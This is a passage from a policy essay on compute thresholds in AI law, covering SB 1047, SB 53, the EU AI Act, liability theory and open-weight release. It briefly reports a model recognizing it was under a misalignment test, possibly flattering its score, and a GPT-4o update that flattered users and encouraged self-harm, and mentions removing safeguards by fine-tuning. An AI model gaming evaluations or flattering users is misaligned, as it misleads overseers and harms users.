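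Newer data suggest the rate may be changing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the main training run, before reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs and better data could account for some of the speedup. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of the finished models' capabilities did not speed up as much. The finding therefore doesn't yield a new efficiency rate, but it makes a constant sixfold rate look doubtful. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually,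 which would leave regulators time to adjust.

Rising spending on compute has the opposite effect, because a fixed threshold catches more models as training runs get larger. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest runs at about fourfold a year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Critics of SB 1047 predicted that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine models while missing capable ones. Both can happen at once, since a company with plenty of chips and ordinary methods can cross the threshold with an unremarkable model while a company with better methods stays under it with a stronger one.

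### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic supplied the kind of evidence that Hooker's essay lacked. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that many of the models had used much less, that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute, and that this matters for regulation.

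Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so total training compute has become a poor indicator of what a model can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run as AI research becomes more productive, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, the production of artificial training data and reinforcement learning all consume it. On this view, the compute available to a company still matters a great deal, even though the compute used to train any one model matters less.

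According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. California's SB 53 also counts those stages, so a Claude model whose total is below 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under that law, however capable it is.

However, Anthropic did not give a figure for each model or say which ones were above the threshold. "Most" may include the smaller and cheaper Claude models, which nobody expected to be near 10^26. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than that. If they did, California's threshold still covers the strongest Claude models but misses some of the next strongest. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate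 synthetic training data, which a recital of the EU AI Act would include.

Nesov's reply also shows how far off an informed outsider can be. He first estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he thought they might have taken a quarter of that, and he revised his assumptions about their size and the number format Anthropic used in training. Heim and Koessler list external verification among the advantages of compute, but while a cloud provider or an auditor could check the total, the public can't.

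Even with these gaps, the disclosure strongly supports the critics' premise. It came in SB 53's first year in force, from one of the companies legislators had most in mind, and it concerns models at or near the top of the field.

The failings of compute are not clearly a reason to reject threshold laws, though critics have usually presented them as one. Governor Gavin Newsom did so when he faulted SB 1047 for overlooking smaller models. If the problem is that dangerous models escape the law, the natural remedy is to cover more models, through a lower threshold or an additional trigger. Anthropic has drawn that conclusion and since June 2026 has proposed a threshold of 10^25, which opponents say would reach too many companies.

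One version of the argument does favour having no threshold at all. If efficiency soon puts every dangerous capability within reach of many developers, a law that covers only the largest runs imposes costs on a few companies and leaves most of the danger in place. The strength of this argument depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first. If it is usually the companies above the threshold, their safety tests and incident reports give everyone else a warning, perhaps a year or more before the capability becomes cheap. Kaplan thinks companies below the threshold could get there first, in which case there might be no warning.

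### Whether another quantity would do better

One alternative to compute is pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in method as well as increases in compute, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

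Kaplan wrote his article mainly to answer this proposal. His objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares it with Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, and 机器之心 reports the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
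| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

The table also bears on how a law should count compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, since later training typically added about 1%. A count that followed their advice would not reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3. California's broader count at least includes the training that produced that difference. The growth of reinforcement learning is therefore good evidence against counting pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against counting total compute. It also supports Hooker's warning about computation at the time of use, because part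 of o1's and o3's scores comes from working through a problem at length before answering.

Kaplan also worries that developers would distort the loss once a limit depended on it. They could make it look worse by changing how they end the pretraining run, without harming the finished product. Compute is harder to manipulate in this way. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold will normally end up with a weaker model, which is the outcome regulators would want. Better methods would let a developer cut compute without weakening the model, but the developer has to invent them first.

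Some dangers may even shrink as compute grows. Anthropic gave four Claude models with similar training after pretraining an automated test for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. Scores, where lower is better, fell steadily as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. A well-behaved model can still be dangerous if it is capable enough to help someone who gets around its safeguards.

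Heim and Koessler accept that other quantities track risk better than compute does. They name direct estimates of risk, tests of capability, and "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by an allowance for better methods. If methods have improved sixfold since the base year, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2×10^26. This would keep the threshold from going out of date if regulators knew the multiplier, but it differs between companies and is among each company's most valuable secrets. Tests of capability measure something much closer to what legislators care about, but they come too late to serve as a first filter. The case for using compute as a first filter has therefore outlasted the case for using it as a measure of danger.

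### Revision, relative thresholds and combined tests

Defenders of thresholds usually reply that regulators can update the number as it becomes outdated. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold without new legislation. California requires a state agency to review its threshold every year, but the legislature would have to enact any change. If progress is sixfold each year, a threshold that was right at one yearly review is off by a factor of six at the next, and by a factor of 36 if the legislature takes two years to act.

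Deciding whether to raise or lower the number may be harder than changing it quickly. To keep catching models of the same capability, a legislature would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 4.6×10^23 within three years. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of that size costs a little over $300,000, which many startups and university laboratories can afford. To keep the law limited to a few large companies, the legislature would instead have to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler give better efficiency as a reason to lower it. They say raising it makes sense if experience shows that the models covered are harmless, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks.

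A single compute threshold can't suit every danger, because whether it should rise or fall over time depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, it remains even when the ability becomes common, and the threshold should fall. If the danger lies mostly in being ahead of everyone's defences, as may be true of some kinds of hacking, an ability matters less once defenders have it too, and the threshold can rise with the frontier.

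Hooker's percentile would automate the second approach. Kumar and Manning examined a similar rule, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster every year. The steady count would keep a regulator's workload manageable.

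A relative threshold has its own problems. A developer can't tell whether it is covered without knowing how much compute its rivals used, which they seldom publish. One company's training run can also change which other models are covered. Suppose the largest run so far took 5×10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5×10^25. If a rival then trains a model with 5×10^27, the threshold rises to 5×10^26, and models between the old and new thresholds are no longer covered, although they are no safer. A regulator could reduce both problems by announcing each year's threshold in advance, based on confidential reports from the year before. A percentile threshold also requires deciding which models to count, because the enormous number of small derivative models people publish would lower it. And any rule that ranks models by compute will miss a model that is ahead because of its methods, as Anthropic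 says some of its models were.

The remaining option is a combined test, whose effect depends largely on whether the law joins the conditions with "and" or "or". New York joins its compute and revenue conditions with "and", as California and Illinois do for their fuller duties. Adding a condition with "and" spares small companies, but it can only reduce the number of models covered, so capable models below the compute threshold remain uncovered. A condition joined with "or" could cover them. Anthropic's proposal uses "or" only between its two financial tests, so a developer must still meet the compute threshold to be covered. The EU AI Act comes closer to an "or" test because the Commission can also designate models below the Act's compute threshold.

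Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. Kaplan proposes something similar for pacing development. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would have access to models before release. Such an index is close to what Hooker recommended in 2024, but a developer could not calculate most of it before training.

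Using the measures in sequence can reduce the difficulty. Developers above a low compute threshold would have to test their models and report the results, and any further duties would depend on those results. Since the first duty is light, the law could set the threshold well below the frontier, where it would miss fewer models and would not need constant revision. This would follow Heim and Koessler's advice more closely than the American state laws do, because those laws have no second stage. A developer above 10^26 FLOP can't avoid its duties by showing that its model is harmless, and a model below the threshold stays exempt even if a test shows it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a filter therefore needs further argument before it can support those laws, especially with a threshold that several leading models have stayed under.

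## Whether the scale of a model can show that its developer is at fault

Some critics say that the American state laws treat a model's size as a sign of fault, because the laws apply above 10^26 FLOP however careful the developer has been. Whether the critics are right depends on the legal effect of crossing each law's threshold, and participants in the debate often conflate four legal ideas with different consequences.

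### Coverage, presumption, duty and culpability

- Coverage means that a rule applies to someone. A restaurant must admit health inspectors whether or not its kitchen is dirty.
- A presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from some other fact. Courts commonly presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but they drop the presumption if the person turns up.
- A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, such as a driver's obligation to watch for pedestrians.
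- Culpability is blame for a particular harm or violation. It normally requires evidence that someone acted intentionally, recklessly or carelessly.

A driver can be subject to licensing rules and owe pedestrians a duty of care for fifty years without ever being culpable for an accident. The threshold laws combine these ideas in different ways:

| Law | Effect of passing the number | General duty of care | Main ground for a penalty |
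|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Coverage | No | Failing to report to the government |
| EU AI Act | A presumption of high capability, which leads to coverage | Partly: the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | An intentional or negligent breach |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Coverage, if training also cost enough | Yes | A breach that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
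| US AI Diffusion Rule | Coverage | No | Exporting without a licence |
| California SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws | Coverage, with a revenue test for the fuller duties | No | Failing to publish, to report or to follow one's own framework |

None of these laws treats a large training run as evidence that the developer did something wrong. SB 1047 came closest to the critics' description because it combined a duty of care with penalties after a disaster. But the attorney general would still have had to show a breach and, according to Carnegie Endowment, consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol and its efforts to reduce risk. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has allowed fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent breaches.

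### The objection in premises

The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. The law should burden people only when they are at fault.
2. Fault depends on what someone did, what they knew or how they used something.
3. The number of operations in a training run is none of these.
4. A rule triggered by training compute therefore burdens developers who have done nothing wrong, and is unjust.

The second premise fairly summarizes how courts assign blame. The third is nearly right, but a developer does know when it is spending tens of millions of dollars on a model that may have abilities no earlier model had. A court could take that as a reason to expect more testing.

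Scale can therefore affect how much care a developer owes without showing that the developer was careless. A well-known formula for negligence makes the difference clear. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that skipping a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and the possible loss is $500 million. If the test would remove a 1% chance of that loss, P × L is $5 million, and a developer who skips the test is negligent. If it would remove only a 0.1% chance, P × L is $500,000, and skipping it is reasonable. These figures are invented, but they show where size comes in. If larger models are more dangerous, P or L goes up, and the developer owes more precautions.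 Whether it took them is a separate question about its conduct.

The first premise is much weaker than the other two. It is a good principle for deciding whom to punish, since few people would accept punishment without fault, but a poor one for deciding whom a rule should cover. Building inspections, food-safety records and aircraft certification all burden people who have done nothing wrong, because such rules are meant to apply before anyone does something wrong. A critic who wants to keep the premise for AI needs a reason to treat AI developers differently from, say, restaurant owners.

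### Ng and LeCun on technology and its applications

The most common such reason is that a model, unlike a restaurant, has no particular use until someone gives it one. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment, opponents complained that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms from using them.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes technologies from applications in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, a submission to a US Senate forum on AI. A technology, such as an electric motor, has many possible uses, while an application, such as a blender, serves a particular one. Ng grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one. But either could drive a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he thinks the law should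 regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. He calls compute a flawed measure of risk for the same reason.

Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, argued against SB 1047 by comparing AI models to motors. If motor makers had to pay whenever someone used a motor to do harm, he wrote, they would shut down or "make motors so tiny as to be useless for most applications". That would prevent guided bombs, but also blenders and dialysis machines. He added that no developer knows how to build a model that nobody can use for harm, since users can trick closed models into giving harmful answers and can train the safeguards out of open ones. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, had made a similar point about the EU's rules. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, he argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C, even though people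 can write malware in it.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, draws a slightly different line. In 2021 he told AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021)). Two years later, in a conversation with Ng about a proposed six-month pause on training large models, he supported regulating "products that get in the hands of people" and opposed regulating research and development (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He then said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. By that test, the government may regulate a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public, as it does drugs and airplanes. For Ng, the same model would still be a technology until someone built a service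 on it.

LeCun has also been more open to some rules than one would expect from his slogan. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told a Senate committee that Meta welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). He objects most strongly to limits on access. In a 2026 speech at a United Nations event, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called fears about cyberattacks and bioweapons greatly overstated and compared limits on access to AI with fifteenth-century limits on the printing press.

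Ng accepts some regulation by size. He proposes stricter transparency rules for an AI company with 100 million users than for a project with 100, and he cites American workplace-safety law, which demands more of large employers. A company does nothing wrong by attracting users or hiring people, so Ng is rejecting the premise that only fault can justify a burden. He disagrees with the threshold laws about which kind of size matters. The number of users is a sensible measure for disinformation, his main example, but it is less useful for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

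Ng also allows an exception for dangerous research. In the 2023 conversation, he said that scientists were right to adopt containment rules for recombinant DNA in 1975, because an engineered virus could have escaped from a laboratory. He gave two reasons for thinking that AI is different. He saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape human control, and he said governments could order a company to shut down its servers, whereas nobody can switch off a pathogen. The second reason does not apply to a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers. His Senate statement illustrates the first with a rough calculation, multiplying probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 1% to get a one in ten million chance that a rogue AI causes human extinction within a century. But the state laws concern much smaller disasters, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, and they cover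 models that help human attackers as well as rogue systems.

Ng and the supporters of thresholds agree that if a technology is dangerous enough, the law may regulate it before anyone misuses it. They disagree about whether AI is that dangerous, which is a question of evidence.

Governments regulate some motors and engines directly, which weakens Ng's motor analogy but doesn't refute his argument. US energy rules set efficiency standards for electric motors by horsepower, but those standards address electricity consumption. Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, but those engines have a known use. The analogy's more important weakness is that a motor needs a great deal of further engineering before it can hurt anyone, whereas a general-purpose model may need only a question. When the company that trained the model also runs the chatbot, rules for the application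 and rules for the technology cover the same company and much the same risks. The distinction matters more when a developer hands a model over to others, and when it uses one internally before any release, since there may then be no application to regulate.

### How the EU presumption works

The European Union has gone further than the American states in separating what a model can do from what its developer did. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

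The EU AI Act's Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it:

1. Before the main training run begins, the developer estimates the total compute the model will use.
2. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.
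3. In the same notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before rejecting it, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and hear its response.
5. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision. If it rejects, they apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk. Making the argument does not suspend them in the meantime.

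The developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects test results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, training data and methods. The developer's arguments can rebut the presumption of high capability only if they are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". This will be harder the further the model is above 10^25 FLOP.

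A developer may contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk (Quinn Emanuel). The second ground is narrow, because the Commission refuses to consider safety measures at this stage. They count later, towards the developer's duty to reduce the risk. This refusal makes sense if classification only identifies powerful models, because a model with good safeguards is still powerful and its safeguards still need checking. It seems harsh if classification is a judgment of the developer, since it ignores the best evidence of good behaviour.

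The first ground should become easier to use over time. The Commission says that "high-impact" is not a fixed level of capability, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 may now be far behind it. The law can therefore release ordinary models that cross an ageing threshold, but each developer has to ask. This procedure may soon matter more. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold despite calls from experts and EU governments.

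It is unclear whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption. Developers make the argument in a notification to the Commission, and the procedure in the guidelines doesn't provide for publishing the argument or the decision. Developers also have reasons not to try, because the duties continue while the Commission decides, a later change to the model can reopen the question, and a company has to argue that its new model is not among the best. Without a known case, it is hard to say whether the presumption can be rebutted in practice.

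### Why the law imposes burdens without blame

Supporters of threshold laws reply that safety rules routinely apply to people who are not at fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" for deciding whom a policy covers. On this view, a compute threshold is like a rule requiring sprinklers in buildings above a certain height. Supporters of SB 1047 added that its duties were lighter than those in many licensed industries. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the bill required no licence and no permission before training. In an article the same month, Bengio (2024) stressed that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks.

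This reply rebuts the claim that being covered by a rule implies guilt, but it doesn't show that a particular burden is fair. A sprinkler rule would be unjust if it bankrupted half the owners it covered and prevented few fires, even though it didn't imply that any of them had committed arson.

Another reply draws on strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Someone who demolishes a building with explosives must normally pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful the work was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

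Ng's claim that nobody can build a misuse-proof model helps to meet part of that test, since it implies that some risk remains after reasonable care. The rest is harder to meet. Ng and LeCun deny that the risk is highly significant, and a court would want evidence about a particular model, which a count of operations does not provide. Most of the feared harms also involve a criminal who chooses to misuse the model, and US courts have generally refused to classify gun making as an abnormally dangerous activity when customers shoot people. Strict liability shows that the law sometimes makes careful people pay damages, but it gives limited support to the threshold laws, none of which imposes it.

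The EU is about to apply strict liability to software without any compute threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that EU product-liability rules will treat standalone software as a product from December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that its maker was careless.

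Liability also divides the critics. Constantin reports that Sacks, the Trump adviser, wants product liability, rather than an approval process, to discipline AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) calls for "zero liability at the model layer" and for laws aimed at malicious users. Under Sacks's approach, the threat of lawsuits gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm and could replace some duties imposed in advance. Midha's proposal removes those duties as well as the threat of lawsuits against developers. If someone misuses a model to cause a disaster, the victims can sue only that person, who may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay for more than a tiny part of the damage.

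The third reply is that developers are often best placed to prevent harm. Economists of law call such a party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argue that making it responsible reduces the total cost of accidents and their prevention. A developer can test a model before release, remove dangerous material from its training data and watch for suspicious use, none of which the victim of an attack can do. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, notes that lawsuits against manufacturers are normal for cars, airplanes and medicine.

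Ng answers that a developer cannot foresee or prevent every misuse. That is a strong reason not to make developers guarantee that no harm will occur, but a weaker reason to excuse them from reasonable precautions. Carmakers can't prevent every crash either, and they still have to fit seat belts. The argument from prevention also doesn't justify a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in particular, since a developer below it may be just as able to test its model.

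### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases show the difference between these ideas. In the first, a large company trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP that never harms anyone. In the second, a small company trains a model on genetic sequences with 2×10^24 FLOP and publishes it without testing, and someone uses it to design a virus that kills sixty people. In the third, a large company tests its model thoroughly and installs good safeguards, but a stranger gets around them, gets expert help with a pathogen from the model, and causes a similar outbreak.

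| Rule | Large model, no harm | Small genetic model, untested | Large model, misused despite precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must evaluate the model and reduce risks; may contest | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | Must report the incident; no fine without a culpable breach |
| SB 1047, if enacted | Would have needed a safety protocol, audits and a shutdown ability | Not covered | No penalty if the company met its duties |
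| SB 53 and similar laws | Must publish a framework | Not covered | Must report the incident; no penalty for the outbreak itself |
| Rules on applications only | No duty until someone puts it to a regulated use | Punish the user | Punish the user |
| Negligence law | No claim | Developer may be liable | Developer probably not liable |
| Strict liability, if a court applied it | No claim | Developer may be liable | Developer may be liable |

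The company in the first case has some reason to complain, since it pays for evaluations and paperwork that turn out to be unnecessary. But nobody knew that beforehand, just as a building inspector doesn't know which buildings will never catch fire. The result seems fair if the duties cost little compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent on the training run. It is harder to defend if the duties continue after good evidence shows that the model is harmless. In the EU, only models that are behind the frontier or otherwise exceptional can be exempted, and the state laws allow no exemptions.

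The threshold laws do worst in the second case. The developer was reckless but owed no duty under any of them, while the careful company in the first case had to file documents. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold would not cover this model, because it extends only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that handles only genetic sequences would not qualify, just as narrow models for games or weather do not. Biden's order would have required a report under its lower threshold for biological models, but it is no longer in force.

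The developer might still be held responsible. Negligence law has no compute threshold, so the victims' families could argue that a reasonable company would have tested such a model before publishing it. They would have to prove that the misuse was foreseeable and that testing would have prevented it, and any payment would come after sixty deaths. Rules on applications would do somewhat better than the threshold laws here if they included checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. Those checks might stop the user before the virus is made, but the rules would still not apply to the careless developer.

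In the third case, the outbreak alone does not prove a violation under almost any rule in the table. The company must report what happened, and an investigation may find that it broke its own framework. Critics of SB 1047 say they want this outcome, and Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, disputed her claim that the bill would have made developers answer for every misuse.

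It is harder to say whether the company should still pay the victims. Neither the company nor the victims did anything wrong, but the company profited from offering the model. Strict liability would make the company pay, and it could recover the cost through higher prices or insurance, as a demolition firm does. That cost could also deter companies from offering useful models whose benefits go mostly to other people. Courts can weigh these considerations without treating a model's size as proof that its developer was at fault.

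Midha compares developers in this position to a carmaker whose customer modifies a car and then crashes it. The comparison supports limits on liability, since carmakers don't normally pay for such crashes. But carmakers must meet safety standards before they sell any cars, so the comparison is not an argument against duties before release. It is also harder to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer then invites people to modify the model.

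## How the duties bear on models released with open weights

Several duties in these laws depend on the developer still controlling its model after release. A developer that publishes its model's weights may therefore be unable to meet duties that are routine for the developer of a closed model.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log the request, run a separate program that screens it for misuse, ban the customer, and replace or withdraw the model. Once people run the model on their own machines, this control breaks down in several ways:

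1. The developer no longer sees the requests, so it doesn't know who is using the model or for what.
2. Screening programs are separate from the weights, and users who don't want them can leave them off.
3. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but further training can undo it.
4. Whoever removes the safeguards can upload the result, and people without the skill to do it themselves can then download it.
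5. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

An attacker can remove the safeguards with little effort by training the model on a small number of harmful examples, and can get the original model to write them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

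*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

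In practice, open and closed models differ less than this contrast suggests. Users also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning services that can override safeguards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous open model, which stops many casual users, though not determined ones. Running the largest open models also takes expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

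### The duties compared

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model | Who finds it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework; undergo audits | Can comply | Can comply | Neither |
| Test before release | Test the product as customers will use it | Also test what others could turn it into | Open developer |
| Protect the weights from theft | As long as the model is in use | Only until release | Closed developer |
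| Be able to shut the model down | Switch off the servers | Switch off its own copies only | Open developer, if the law counts other people's copies |
| Report incidents | Logs reveal many of them | Outsiders must report them | Neither, if the duty covers only known incidents |
| Monitor use and fix flaws | Directly | Through indirect signals; users may ignore a fix | Open developer |
| Answer for derivative models | Can inspect fine-tuning done on its own service | Can't see or refuse it | Open developer |

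The shutdown duty drew the loudest complaints. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener about an earlier draft of SB 1047, a16z (2024) argued that the bill's "kill switch" covered every large model, whether or not the developer controlled it, and that hackers could exploit it like a backdoor in encryption. The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and any models and derivatives "controlled by" a developer. A developer of open models could have complied by being able to switch off its own servers. But the duty would have achieved little for open models, because the copies most likely to cause harm would have kept running elsewhere.

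Incident reporting would have worked similarly under SB 1047. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, and the duty would have covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. An open developer wouldn't have broken the law by failing to report what it had no way of knowing. The public would have been worse off, because the state would have received fewer warnings about open models than about closed ones.

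Monitoring is harder to reconcile with open release. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. An open developer can study published derivatives, watch for abuse of similar closed models and ask users to report problems, but these are poor substitutes for logs of how the model is used. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, acknowledges this difficulty. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

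The SB 1047 clauses that most affected open-weight models got less attention than the kill switch requirement. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that prevented the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would also have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause or materially enable such harm. Unlike the kill switch requirement, these clauses covered even copies the developer did not control. A closed developer could have pointed to its screening programs and account bans, while an open developer could have relied only on safeguards built into the weights. If the open developer knew how cheaply others could remove those safeguards, it would have had trouble showing that relying on them was reasonable care.

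### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less compute at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a model fine-tuned for $10 million or less as neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

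That may have been a drafting mistake, since people usually remove safeguards through cheap fine-tuning. The original developer would still have had some responsibility. The bill required safety protocols to describe how testing assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and the original model might still have "materially enabled" the harm.

Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning compute greater than one third of the original training compute. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. If the modifying company doesn't know the original figure and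 can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a company publishes a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, which it trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (3.3×10^13) ≈ 2×10^26 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the training cost about $140 million, so the model passes both of SB 1047's tests. In the EU, a company that modifies it becomes a provider above 2×10^26 ÷ 3, or about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. Four other companies then fine-tune the model:

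| Fine-tuning compute | Computing cost | SB 1047, if enacted | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^19 FLOP (10 million tokens) | $42 | Neither a new covered model nor, read literally, a derivative | Not a new provider |
| 2×10^25 FLOP | $14 million | Derivative; the original developer's duties extend to it | Not a new provider |
| 4×10^25 FLOP | $28 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer | Not a new provider |
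| 8×10^25 FLOP | $56 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer | New provider |

If the first company had kept its training compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the EU threshold would drop to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or about $2.3 million of computing. The fine-tuners in the second and third rows would then become providers too, so one company's secrecy can impose duties on the companies that build on its model.

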